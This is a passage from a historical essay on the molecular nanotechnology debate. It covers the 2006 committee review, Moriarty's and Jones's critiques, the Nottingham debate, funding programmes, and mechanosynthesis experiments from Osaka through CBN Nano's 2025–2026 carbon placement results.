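The committee looked at two technologies that might lead there. One was chipmaking. Manufacturers were then making circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide, and if they kept halving that width every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, although silicon transistors would stop working before then. The other was the scanning probe, which had already gone further in the laboratory. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues had used an STM tip to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. Australian physicists had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon using Lyding's method of knocking hydrogen off the surface. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning at atomic dimensions, but it saw "a vast gulf" between these slow experiments and a production line.

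The other technology was engineered biology. Researchers had fitted a rotating protein motor into an artificial device and redesigned the motor so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Christian Schafmeister, a chemist who spoke at the workshop, was making short chains from building blocks joined by two bonds instead of one, which gave the chains fixed shapes. These chains could help with the least supported step in Drexler's 1981 plan, the move from soft proteins to stiffer machinery.

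Drexler's own designs were harder to judge. The committee accepted that they used established scientific knowledge but found few experiments on the key ideas. It wrote that the work was outside the mainstream of both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things people can build more or less immediately. It compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space rockets and to then-current studies of space elevators. These comparisons suggest different prospects for Drexler's designs, since people later built space rockets but have not built a space elevator.

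The committee concluded that the range of reactions such systems could repeat, their error rates, their speed and their energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." Smalley was referring to the range of reactions when he spoke of a very short list. The error rate limits how complicated a product can be, speed determines how much a factory makes in a day, and efficiency determines how much heat it has to get rid of. Lee and Ho's work with carbon monoxide and iron did not provide a figure for any of the four.

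The committee thought research money was best spent on investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations, link them to abstract models and so guide the long-term vision. It wanted the scientific communities to agree on a few basic experimental steps, and on proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right. It also warned that modeling can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.

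### Competing readings

Supporters welcomed the chapter. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, called it "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC", though she thought some advocates might have wanted more. She praised the proposed experiments, asked for the NNI to fund them, and guessed that Diamandis had played a big part in the result. Sceptics could quote the chapter too, because the committee wrote that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could do, and that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

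| Reading | What the committee's text allows |
|---|---|
| Nanofactories are feasible | No. The committee noted the arguments for them without endorsing them. |
| Nanofactories are impossible | No. The committee named no law or effect that rules them out. |
| Some positioned reactions work | Yes. The committee cited experiments with scanning probes. |
| Calculations are enough to judge a factory | No. The committee could not predict performance from them. |
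| Experiments deserve public money | Yes, if investigators tie them to models. |

The summary of *A Matter of Size* is less hopeful than the chapter. In the chapter, the committee wrote that many scientists foresee building nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up in the long term. The summary omits this and adds that the committee learned of no verifiable experimental results that would support a reliable prediction. The summary also lists the committee's formal recommendations to the government, which cover matters such as advisory panels, education and spending data, but not the experiments. The committee had called the experiments "appropriate" without naming an agency, a sum or a date, so no official had to act on them.

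### Moriarty asks for the steps

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who studied surfaces with scanning probes, had already begun to identify the missing experiments. By early 2005 he and Phoenix had corresponded at length about mechanosynthesis, and the physicist Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield posted the exchange on his blog, Soft Machines. Moriarty asked for specific reactions in a specific order, probe tips whose structure an experimenter would know, and an explanation of how the process would still work if the surface rearranged itself.

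These were practical questions for anyone with a probe microscope. An experimenter often doesn't know how the last few atoms on the tip are arranged, and a light touch against the surface can rearrange them. Two tips that differ by one atom may attract a molecule with different strengths, so a reaction that worked one day may fail the next with what looks like the same tip.

A half-built structure has unsatisfied bonds and may rearrange before the next piece arrives. The formula for how long a bond lasts also gives the average time before a rearrangement, if the energy barrier to that change replaces the bond's strength. Drexler's machine would add a piece every microsecond, and at room temperature a barrier of about 10 kilocalories per mole would hold the structure for that long on average. An experimenter who takes an hour over each step needs a barrier of about 23 kilocalories per mole,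 or 6 if everything is cooled to 77 kelvin. Early experiments are therefore harder than the mature process in this respect, and a calculation based only on the finished product will miss the difficulty.

In *Nanotechnology*, Moriarty (2005) summed up his view with a comparison to computer programming. A programmer can write a complicated program because somebody has already defined the machine language, the processor's basic instructions. He argued that *Nanosystems* described the equivalent of the program but not the detailed chemistry, specific to each material, needed to carry out its instructions. Nobody had yet performed even the simplest reaction in the book, in which a tip pulls a single hydrogen atom off a surface by mechanical force.

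Moriarty also accepted more of Drexler's case than Smalley had. He called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules "demonstrably valid" and thought an experimental programme to develop it would be laudable and exciting. He rejected the claim that machines using this chemistry could make virtually anything, because he expected it to work only for a narrow, carefully chosen set of materials. He noted that this was why *Nanosystems* concentrated on diamond capped with hydrogen.

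This moved the dispute further than the argument about fingers had, because Moriarty asked about one reaction at a time, whereas Smalley's claim had to cover every possible design. A supporter could answer Moriarty with a calculation, an experimenter could check it, and both could learn something for the next attempt if it failed. Showing that Moriarty was wrong would also take only modest resources, and he later tried some of the reactions himself.

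### The debate at Nottingham

On 26 August 2005, supporters and sceptics met in public at Nottingham, during a summer school for surface scientists. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) published the transcript in *Nanotechnology*. J. Storrs Hall of Nanorex, a company that wrote software for designing molecular machines, and David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, argued for Drexler's approach. Many of the questioners worked with surfaces every day.

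Peter Feibelman questioned the simulations behind the animations of molecular gears. They relied on force fields, which are simple formulas used in place of full quantum mechanics. Feibelman said that in his experience force fields were typically terrible, and that without validation nobody could know whether a simulation meant anything. Hall largely agreed, saying that the available formulas had been poor in many of the cases he cared about. He was developing a new one but would not trust his life to it until some experiments had confirmed it. Jones suggested checking whether a simulation could reproduce how real surfaces rearrange.

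Trevor Rayment then asked whether there was any known chemistry for building something atom by atom. Hall said the best so far was a 2005 paper by Damian Allis and Drexler, which calculated the energies involved in transferring carbon to a surface. He described the work as fairly preliminary. He saw no obstacle that would rule the approach out, and blamed slow progress on a shortage of people. His answer was much more modest than Drexler's claim in Washington six months earlier, and much easier to act on.

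Another questioner, James Hayton, said that surface scientists struggle to keep even small samples free of defects. Forrest replied that a machine able to build with atomic precision could also keep contamination out, but conceded that this was very difficult with present technology. This reply doesn't explain how anyone could build the first machine, which would need a clean environment that only a later machine could maintain. Jones thought contamination was the more serious form of the friction problem. Simulated gears have perfect surfaces with every bond satisfied, he said, but a stray molecule caught between two moving parts can break into reactive fragments and cause unintended reactions.

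### Soft machines

Jones's main objection was to the use of biology as an existence proof. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, August 2004), he had argued that a radical nanotechnology could bring great benefits and that the question was how best to achieve it. He agreed with Drexler that cells prove sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible, but he thought the machines in cells work on different principles from those in *Nanosystems*.

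A pump or a gearbox obeys Newton's law, F = ma, in a straightforward way: push a heavy part and it keeps moving. In water at the scale of a protein, inertia hardly matters. The motion follows a version of the Langevin equation,

γv = F + random force,

where v is the speed, γ measures the drag of the water, F is the steady push and the random force comes from water molecules hitting the machine. A protein 10 nanometres across and moving at a metre a second would coast less than a hundredth of a nanometre once the push stopped, a small fraction of an atom's width.

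Drexler knew about these effects and proposed stiff materials and a vacuum to get around them. Jones argued that living things exploit them. Random collisions bring the parts of a self-assembling structure together and supply the motion that lets a muscle protein change shape. He cited ATP synthase, a rotating enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, as more than 95% efficient. He thought engineers who wanted to match such machines should either borrow parts from cells or copy their design principles in artificial materials. He expected a nanobot, if anyone made one, to look something like a bacterium.

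Hall drew a different lesson from the same enzyme, ATP synthase. Cats and dogs have no wheels, but ATP synthase has a shaft that carries torque, and some bacteria have propellers. Evolution produced these mechanisms only at the nanoscale, so he thought physics at that scale must favour mechanical engineering. His examples show that rotating machinery can work at the nanoscale, but like the ribosome, they are soft and run in water.

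Forrest answered that whether the machines were soft or hard mattered less than whether they could do the job. His logic was right, since one design's success does not make another impossible, but Jones had not claimed that it did. Jones limited his argument to warm, wet conditions and said he could imagine Drexler's technology working in a very good vacuum at three kelvin. He doubted that anyone could connect such a machine to the outside world without exposing it to outside conditions. His objection means that biology is not evidence for stiff machines. It also gives a reason to expect problems with them, but these are engineering problems that experiments could measure.

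Jones wrote in his blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that nanotechnology could still have a large effect on the economy even if diamond-like machines proved impossible or impractical. A reader replied that *Nanosystems* also laid the groundwork for building other strongly bonded solids, some of them in solution. Having more routes improves the proposal's chance of success, but it also means that a failure with diamond would not settle the dispute. It is therefore more important for supporters to say which route they would try first and what result would make them abandon it.

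### A road map

Supporters set out a more specific plan in *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), which grew out of workshops at the Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. Battelle, a research organisation that helps run US government laboratories, led the project with the Foresight Institute, by then renamed the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Most of the money came from the Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems, where Bill Joy had been chief scientist when he called for limits on such research.

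The steering committee was far more distinguished than any group that had previously worked with Drexler on the subject. It included the chemists Paul Alivisatos, Charles Lieber and Fraser Stoddart, the DNA nanotechnologist Nadrian Seeman, and senior managers from Oak Ridge and Brookhaven. Hall, Forrest, Freitas and Jones took part in the workshops and working groups, though Jones is not among those who supplied written material. The participants spoke for themselves, not their employers, so the national laboratories did not endorse the plan by hosting the meetings.

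The authors set out three stages, or horizons, and their summary table attaches no dates to them:

| | Ways of building | Structures | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon I | Ribosomes, self-assembly, scanning probes | DNA frameworks with 1,000 distinct attachment sites | Sensors, cancer drugs, 5-nanometre logic elements |
| Horizon II | Artificial molecular machines working in solvents | Systems of 1,000 components, about 100 nanometres across | Artificial immune systems, very dense computer memory |
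| Horizon III | Machines in fully controlled surroundings, feeding larger assembly systems | Complex systems from a micrometre to more than a metre across | Extremely powerful laptops, removal of greenhouse gases, general manufacturing |

This was Drexler's 1981 route in more detail, starting with soft molecules and moving towards stiffer ones. DNA now filled much of the role he had given to proteins. Researchers could fold it into frameworks of about a million atoms, and the authors wanted to attach designed proteins at chosen points to hold other components in place.

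Meeting several of the nearer goals would also have answered Moriarty. These goals included STM tips with stable, reproducible and atomically precise structures, and tools that could pick up a molecule in a known arrangement, transfer it, and detect both the capture and the release. Another was a positioning system accurate to better than 0.1 nanometres in at least three directions of motion. Scientists who did not believe in nanofactories could still test each of these capabilities and would find them useful.

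The roadmap attracted a wider coalition partly by defining atomically precise manufacturing broadly, as any process that uses a controlled sequence of operations to build atomically precise structures. By that definition it already existed, in ribosomes and in scanning probe laboratories. A DNA chemist and a believer in diamond machinery could now share a research agenda, much as catalyst chemists and chip makers had shared the NNI. But a better DNA framework would also count as progress, even if it added little evidence that stiff machines were feasible. The recommendations list what researchers should develop, but not what result, at any stage, would be a reason to stop.

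## 2003–2024: small grants, slow experiments and a dispute left open

In 2006 the National Research Council called for experiments to guide work on molecular manufacturing, but it named no agency to pay for them. Over the next two decades, a few groups ran such experiments anyway, on small grants and often for other purposes.

### Silicon atoms moved by force alone

An important result came in 2003, when a group at Osaka University used only mechanical force to pull a chosen atom out of a silicon surface and put a single atom back into a gap. They needed no voltage because they used an atomic force microscope (AFM), which measures the force between tip and surface instead of an electric current. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. The group cooled the surface and brought the last atom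 of the tip so close to the chosen atom that the chemical force between the two freed the chosen atom from its neighbours.

This was mechanosynthesis in the strict sense, and it was better evidence for the reaction claim than Lee and Ho's work, which had relied partly on voltage. But the group had only removed silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put them back, using a tip whose exact structure they did not know.

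Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues, also at Osaka, went further in 2008. *A new manipulation method based on atomic force microscopy* (2008), an announcement from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, describes a repeatable swap between the atom at the end of the tip and an atom in the surface. The group started with tin atoms on silicon and swapped in silicon atoms one at a time to write the letters "Si". The pattern held at room temperature, and they used a sideways swap to move a stray silicon atom out of the pattern, a simple kind of error correction. But a swap leaves the number of atoms in the surface unchanged, so no series of swaps can build upwards.

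### A tool for placing carbon

Drexler's supporters wanted to build with diamond. Freitas and Merkle had founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000 to work out how, and it came to include 23 researchers in four countries, nearly all of them theorists. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Their best-studied tool would place two carbon atoms at a time. It is a small, diamond-like cage of carbon with two germanium atoms built into one end to hold the pair. Germanium bonds to carbon more weakly than carbon does, so the designers expected the pair to detach from the tool and stay on the diamond surface.

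In 2004 they and two colleagues calculated the energy at each stage. Lowering the tool until the pair touched the diamond released about 3 electronvolts, or 69 kilocalories per mole, so that step should happen easily. Pulling the tool away was harder, and here they ran into the sticky-fingers problem that Smalley, their opponent, had described. Leaving the pair on the diamond took about 5 electronvolts, more than tearing it back off. In simulated withdrawals the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time.

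A more detailed simulation in 2006 gave a much better result, with the germanium tool working at both room temperature and 80 kelvin and the silicon one only at 80 kelvin. Both results could be consistent with the energies, because the outcome of pulling on a tool depends on which bonds break first as well as on which final state has less energy. Still, much the same people had studied the same tool twice and got opposite answers, which is a good reason to want an experiment.

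The 2004 calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tip would pick up hydrogen from the side of another tool and become useless, so a factory would have to keep its tools apart.

In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a "minimal toolset" of nine tools made from hydrogen, carbon and germanium. By their calculations, the tools could build more copies of themselves, reload from simple feedstock molecules, and make diamond, graphite and other stiff hydrocarbons. They analyzed 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps and checked 354 unwanted side reactions. Supporters now had a list that a chemist could check line by line, 18 years after Garfinkel had asked what a limited set of tools could build.

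### What a simulation can establish

Quantum chemistry calculates the energy of a given arrangement of atoms from the behaviour of their electrons. Exact calculation is feasible only for the smallest systems, so chemists approximate. For tools of this size, they usually use density functional theory, which works from the overall density of electrons. The computing required grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as much. With the most trusted standard method, it grows as the seventh power, so doubling the number of atoms takes about 128 times as much.

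The method that needs less computing can easily get an energy barrier wrong by a few kilocalories per mole. Suppose it overestimates the gap between the wanted reaction and an unwanted one by 4 kilocalories per mole. Wrong outcomes will then be e^(4/kT) times as common as predicted, according to the rate formula, or about 800 times at room temperature and 80 billion times at 80 kelvin. Designers can allow for this with a margin. An error rate of one in 10⁸ needs a gap of 11 kilocalories per mole at room temperature but only 3 at 80 kelvin, so a tool designed for a gap of 7 at 80 kelvin would still meet the target if the true gap were 4 smaller.

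Simulating the motion directly cannot replace calculating barriers, because the computer has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond and so needs a billion steps to follow one microsecond. Only a few runs are practical, and a few successes are weak evidence about rare failures. If N runs all succeed, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in 10⁸ would therefore take about 300 million runs, all successful.

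So the case for reliability depends on barriers, and someone has to think of each wrong outcome before calculating its barrier. The toolset paper can show that 354 side reactions are unlikely, but it can't rule out others that nobody has thought of. Simulations are better at eliminating bad designs, as the 2004 results for silicon show. They also assume the tool already exists and the surface is clean and flat.

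### Ten months with diamond

British funders paid for the most direct attempt at an experiment. In January 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held a week-long workshop, led by Richard Jones, on "software control of matter" at the scale of atoms and molecules. It then funded three projects, none of which depended on diamond. One was on positional assembly, one on a "matter compiler" that would turn a design into assembly steps, and one on machinery that would join chemical units in a programmed order.

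The following year the council gave Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham about $3 million over five years to try mechanosynthesis, starting with diamond. Moriarty's long correspondence with supporters had led to a collaboration with Freitas and Merkle, although he still doubted much of their programme. The grant meant that a sceptic with the right instruments would test reactions the supporters had proposed, which neither side had managed to arrange in 2003.

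The group never got as far as a reaction. After ten months they had a few poorly resolved AFM images of the diamond surface. Moriarty later said the main problem was the tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, which coats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. A diamond surface also takes far more work to prepare than silicon, which forms wide, flat terraces when an electric current heats it to about 1,200 °C.

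After about a year they switched to silicon, where they did much better. Atoms on one common silicon surface sit in pairs that tilt like seesaws, and the group used the force from a tip to flip a chosen pair the other way. This was controlled mechanical chemistry, but it added nothing to the surface.

The diamond work did not test any mechanosynthesis reaction, although it is sometimes cited as a failed test. The experimenters couldn't see the surface, so they couldn't have told whether a carbon pair had landed on it. The work does support Moriarty's earlier complaint that the designs left out the practical steps, since years of calculations about the best tool had not shown that the first obstacle would be repairing the microscope tip.

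### The American programmes

Zyvex Labs, a successor to the company founded to build Drexler's assembler, led the main American effort. Nanowerk's *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant* (2008) reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and a Texas state fund paid a consortium led by Zyvex to develop fabrication with microscope tips. The consortium planned to make silicon structures one at a time at first, and later to make products in volume at practical cost. DARPA (2015) later chose Zyvex as one of ten groups for its Atoms to Product programme, which aimed to assemble atomic-scale pieces into usable components.

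Zyvex refined Lyding's 1994 method, which used an STM tip to remove hydrogen from chosen sites on silicon. Gas molecules then reacted at those sites, but they still arrived at random.

The Department of Energy came closest to funding Drexler's proposal by name, largely because of one official. David Forrest, who had argued for the proposal at Nottingham in 2005, became a technology manager in the department's Advanced Manufacturing Office in October 2012. According to the Foresight Institute, he had known Drexler since they were students at MIT. In August 2015 the office held a workshop in Berkeley on "atomic-scale, defect-free manufacturing" (Department of Energy, *Integrated Nanosystems for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Workshop*, 2016).

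Forrest (2015), in *Integrated Nanosystems for Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, argued to the workshop that the technology could save energy. Materials without defects could be far stronger, so vehicles and other products could weigh 90% less. He estimated a saving of 50 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) a year, or about half of US energy use. The first item on his to-do list was a detailed analysis to check that number. The estimate also depends on the factory claim, because saving that much energy would require making enormous quantities of the material cheaply. Forrest wanted a small demonstration first, partly to "de-risk the concept for funding agencies".

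A call for proposals followed in December 2016. Zyvex Labs' *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017) describes it as the first time a US funding agency had offered money explicitly to develop the technology. The Department of Energy's *Emerging Research Exploration* (2018) lists the awards, five of which went to atomically precise manufacturing. Kaarsberg, Forrest's successor, described their progress in a 2021 talk, *AMO's Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*.

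| Group | Federal share | Goal | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyvex Labs | $2.5 million announced, $1.5 million budgeted | Single foreign atoms at chosen sites in silicon | Automated patterning and devices sensitive to single atoms |
| University of Texas at Dallas | $2.4 million | Microscope tips 100 to 1,000 times faster | Clearer signals from a miniature microscope, and four patents |
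| Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Oxford | $1.2 million | Molecular printers made of DNA | A slow working printer |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | $1.0 million | Removing single atoms from a microscope tip | A molecular tool for extracting atoms, after long delays |
| Temple University | $0.8 million | Catalysts for polyester, made from rigid molecular blocks | Output of blocks up a hundredfold, with defence equipment money |

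The Department of Energy's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)* reports a total of $18.2 million in grants to universities and small businesses. That is about 0.5% of what Congress authorised for nanotechnology in 2003, and only part of the grant money paid for positioned chemistry.

Zyvex's figures show that the most advanced tip-based method still could not place atoms reliably. Owen (2019), in *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials*, reported that the tip could remove hydrogen with less than a one in 10⁸ chance of disturbing a site half a nanometre away. But inserting a phosphorus atom into the silicon at the cleared site worked at most 70% of the time, and the atom could end up one or two lattice spacings from its target. At 70%, a ten-by-ten array would be complete about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts. Owen hoped to reach 100% by using the tip to help insert each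 atom.

The UCLA project was the only one of the five aimed directly at mechanosynthesis, and it addressed Moriarty's tip problem by using molecules on a surface to shape the tip. The Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes the design. Ultraviolet light breaks a bond in a molecule fixed to the surface, exposing a highly reactive atom. The experimenter then lowers the microscope tip until this atom bonds to an unwanted atom on the tip and pulls it off. Repeating this would carve the tip into a known shape, and the same molecule could also be used to image the tip. The project slowed down when a Canadian banknote company bought the team's industrial partner. The partner's later experiments reopened part of the dispute.

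### Machines in water

Drexler himself had moved away from diamond as a first step. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015), he proposed a machine 50 to 100 nanometres across that would assemble itself from protein or DNA and work in liquid. Pulses of coloured light would drive its motors. A tool would make one site on the product reactive, and a building block about a nanometre wide would drift in and attach there without the machine having to carry it.

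This design avoids both of Smalley's finger problems, because nothing grips the block or has to release it. It also needs much less stiffness. By Drexler's wobble formula, spacing the sites 1 nanometre apart instead of 0.1 cuts the stiffness needed by a factor of 100. Drexler calculated that a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre would keep misses below one in 10¹⁴, whereas a diamond arm placing single atoms would need about 30.

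The Dana-Farber and Oxford project built something similar. In *A DNA molecular printer capable of programmable positioning and patterning*, Benson, Carrascosa Marzo and colleagues (2022) thank Drexler for inspiration and cite both his 1981 paper and *Nanosystems*. They built the printer with DNA origami, a method from 2006 in which hundreds of short DNA strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. A sleeve slides along a rail, and the rail slides along a frame, much as in a desktop 3D printer. Adding particular DNA strands to the liquid locks the sleeve at one of 56 positions about 10 nanometres apart. A strand on the sleeve then triggers a reaction on the surface beneath it.

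The printer worked, but imprecisely. Of the devices that had a sleeve, 51% held it in the programmed position. The group printed two dots in opposite corners amid a good deal of stray "ink", and repositioning the sleeve took hours. In simulations, the locked sleeve still had 2.5 to 5 nanometres of play. If that is a typical wobble, the machine is at least several hundred times too soft for Drexler's 1-nanometre blocks. Benson and colleagues suggest stiffer beams and tighter joints, and think repositioning could take only a few seconds.

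Other chemists built machines from much smaller molecules, and this work won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That year a group at Manchester reported a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule at one end of a platform and sets it down at the other. Changes in the acidity of the liquid drive the arm. Protein design was the first step of Drexler's 1981 plan. By the 2010s researchers could make proteins that fold and assemble as designed, with close to atomic accuracy, and work in the field won a share of the 2024 chemistry prize.

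These results support much of what Drexler wrote in 1981. People can design proteins, build machines from folded molecules and use those machines to choose where a reaction happens. The results support the machine claim for soft devices that work in water, with high error rates and very few steps. They provide almost no evidence for stiff machinery in a vacuum, and Jones could fairly point out that the successes came from the kind of machine he had recommended. Drexler still expected each generation of soft machines to build a stiffer one, but nobody had done this even once. If soft machines turn out to be good enough for most purposes, there may be little reason to build stiffer ones.

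### Why the argument stopped

Nobody refuted molecular nanotechnology in these years. No experimenter tried a diamond reaction and found that it failed, and no theorist showed that the nine-tool set could not work.

Lack of money is a better explanation, and supporters have often given it. But in 2008 a capable group had a grant for the most direct test anyone had proposed, and within about a year the group had turned to silicon. More money might have paid for a microscope designed for the difficulties of imaging diamond. A university group would still have had to choose between publishing steadily on silicon and spending years learning to image a diamond surface.

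I think loss of interest explains the most, and the difficulty of the work explains much of the loss of interest.

The first steps toward diamond mechanosynthesis yielded nothing to sell, most chemists expected them to fail, and the Nanofactory Collaboration had only one experimental team. Once that team moved on, published work on the subject nearly stopped. The dispute mostly died a natural death in Beauchamp's sense, so the way it ended is weak evidence about who was right.

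Three outside assessments of the proposal were inconclusive. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed the technology's risks in 2015 and found little consensus on whether it was feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when. That was a fair summary, but it came before the Energy Department's grants and the DNA printer, so the reviewers could not know whether modest, targeted funding would produce anything.

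In 2022, Snodin guessed that the world had come about 10% of the way in 35 years, and that $10 million to $100 million a year was going to reasonably well-aimed work. He thought most of it went to Zyvex and the Canadian banknote company, whose approach he did not consider the most promising. He stressed that his numbers were unstable. The Canadian company had released so little that he could count its funding but could not judge its results.

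In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal asked Moriarty what had happened to the diamond experiments, and much of the public account of them comes from that exchange. Titotal called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Titotal added that stalled research can revive if someone finds a better way to image the surface. Titotal based the estimate on the published record, which had almost nothing on the subject after 2013, and the Canadian company published its first mechanosynthesis results only in 2025.

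## 2019–2026: controlled mechanical chemistry in the laboratory

On 10 July 2019 the Canadian government announced that it would invest C$40 million in CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that planned to sell products made with every atom in the right place. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) put the project's total cost at C$220 million. According to BetaKit, the other C$180 million was the Canadian Bank Note Company's own money. Canadian Bank Note makes passports and polymer banknotes, and it wanted security features that forgers could not copy. The project's budget was roughly nine times the total of the US Department of Energy's grants for atomically precise manufacturing.

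### Where the company came from

Damian Allis, whose 2005 calculations with Drexler came up in the Nottingham debate, gives the company's history in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his blog, Somewhereville. In 2008 he joined Nanofactory Corporation, along with two of the best-known supporters of diamond nanotechnology. Canadian Bank Note acquired the company in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. The government describes the two firms as sister companies.

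Allis does not name the two supporters, but they are almost certainly Freitas and Merkle. Both are among the inventors on *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, a patent that CBN Nano Technologies owns, and co-authors of the company's three main experimental papers. They had spent years calculating how such tools should work, and now had a laboratory and dozens of colleagues to try them.

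The company published almost nothing about its experiments until August 2025. A paper that month, announced in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), described molecules that stand on a silicon surface and hold up a small carbon group.

### Swapping the tip and the sample

In an ordinary STM, a sharp metal tip scans a flat sample. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that gets around Moriarty's problem of the unknown tip by swapping the two roles. The moving part has a flat end, where the building happens, and molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the sharp tips.

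The moving part is a silicon chip with a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall etched into it. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans the top of the pyramid and leaves a flat terrace of silicon atoms tens of nanometres across. The group could clean the same chip this way at least a dozen times. They had also tried to prepare probes inside the microscope by pressing them into the surface and passing a current, but that took from a few hours to a month and gave unpredictable results. Tip repair had held up Moriarty's group in its work on diamond, so a quick and repeatable way to get a clean surface was a large part of the advance.

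The molecule most often used is a small cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom built into it. Its three legs bond to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms sit in a row on top of the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. The molecule is closely related to the carbon-placing tool that Freitas and Merkle had studied by computer in 2004, but it is attached to a surface instead of the end of an arm. Chemists make it in bulk by ordinary methods and can check its structure before it goes into the microscope.

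A single reaction goes like this:

1. The operator moves the chip over a molecule. Current flows through the molecule and traces the atoms on the flat end of the chip, so the molecule serves as the imaging tip.
2. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts knocks off the iodine. The carbon underneath now has an unpaired electron and will bond to almost anything it touches. The image changes height by 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres and becomes less sharp. Ultraviolet light, which chemists know breaks bonds between carbon and iodine, produces the same change.
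3. The operator lines up the bare carbon with the target and sets the voltage to zero, so that no current flows.
4. The chip moves towards the molecule by a set distance and pulls back. If a new image shows no change, the operator tries again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
5. When something has changed, the operator moves the chip over a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the same spot. The fresh molecule can then carry out the next reaction there.

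The zero voltage matters because Lee and Ho's reaction in 1999 had relied partly on voltage. Barrera and colleagues calculated that a hydrogen atom on the chip at first faces a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (28 kilocalories per mole) to bonding with the carbon. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks to nothing, and the hydrogen forms a bond with the carbon that is about 2 electronvolts more stable. The microscope was at 4.4 kelvin, where heat would essentially never carry an atom over the original barrier. The movement of the chip drove the reaction, with some help from quantum tunnelling, which lets the hydrogen through slightly before the barrier is gone.

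### Removing hydrogen

The first of the three papers, from December 2025, reports that the group capped the chip with hydrogen and removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In the one failure, the molecule broke between two approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped the hydrogen from a large area.

The paper's supplement, however, shows that only 20 of the 27 atoms came from the intended site. The group then tried to remove a second hydrogen next to the first, and did so in all 24 trials, 21 of them on target. The reaction was therefore very reliable, removing a hydrogen in 51 of 52 trials, but it removed the intended one in only 41. The second figure matters more for mechanosynthesis, since the point of the method is to choose where a reaction happens. At these rates, an attempt to clear two chosen neighbouring sites would succeed about 62% of the time.

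Heat can hardly explain the misses. Drexler's wobble formula predicts that a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wander by only about 0.0025 nanometres at 4.4 kelvin. Errors in lining up the activated molecule are a likelier cause, because it gives a blurred image that no longer shows individual pairs of atoms. The bare site left by the hydrogen can also hop to the neighbouring atom after the reaction. Barrera and colleagues could sometimes push it back by scanning over it, so some of the misses are repairable. These were early tests, and better alignment might remove many of the other misses.

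### Placing carbon

Removing atoms helps prepare a surface, but building also requires adding them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues did this in May 2026 with the same molecule at 4 kelvin (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*).

They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon surface, one on each side of a trough, leaving two reactive sites. They centred an activated molecule under the trough and brought the chip towards it. The outer carbon atom bonded to one silicon atom. When they pulled the chip away, the bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the pair of carbon atoms stayed on the chip. According to the group's calculations, the pair then tipped over and bonded to the second site, forming a bridge across the trough.

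The group could also bring a second molecule up to an existing bridge and add its two carbons, making a bridge of four. This formed a new bond between carbon atoms at a chosen place, which any attempt to build with carbon requires. In their longest demonstration of the method, they made two four-carbon bridges side by side in four steps:

| Step | Successes | Yield | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
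| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

So a complete run of four steps should work about 70% of the time, assuming that the surface is ready and the molecule is working, because the counts start after both. The group prepared the reactive sites with voltage pulses, so the finished structures were not made by mechanical force alone, although the group notes that the mechanical method could also prepare the sites.

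The largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms, in nine separate pairs arranged as an X. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, all nine would succeed about 54% of the time.

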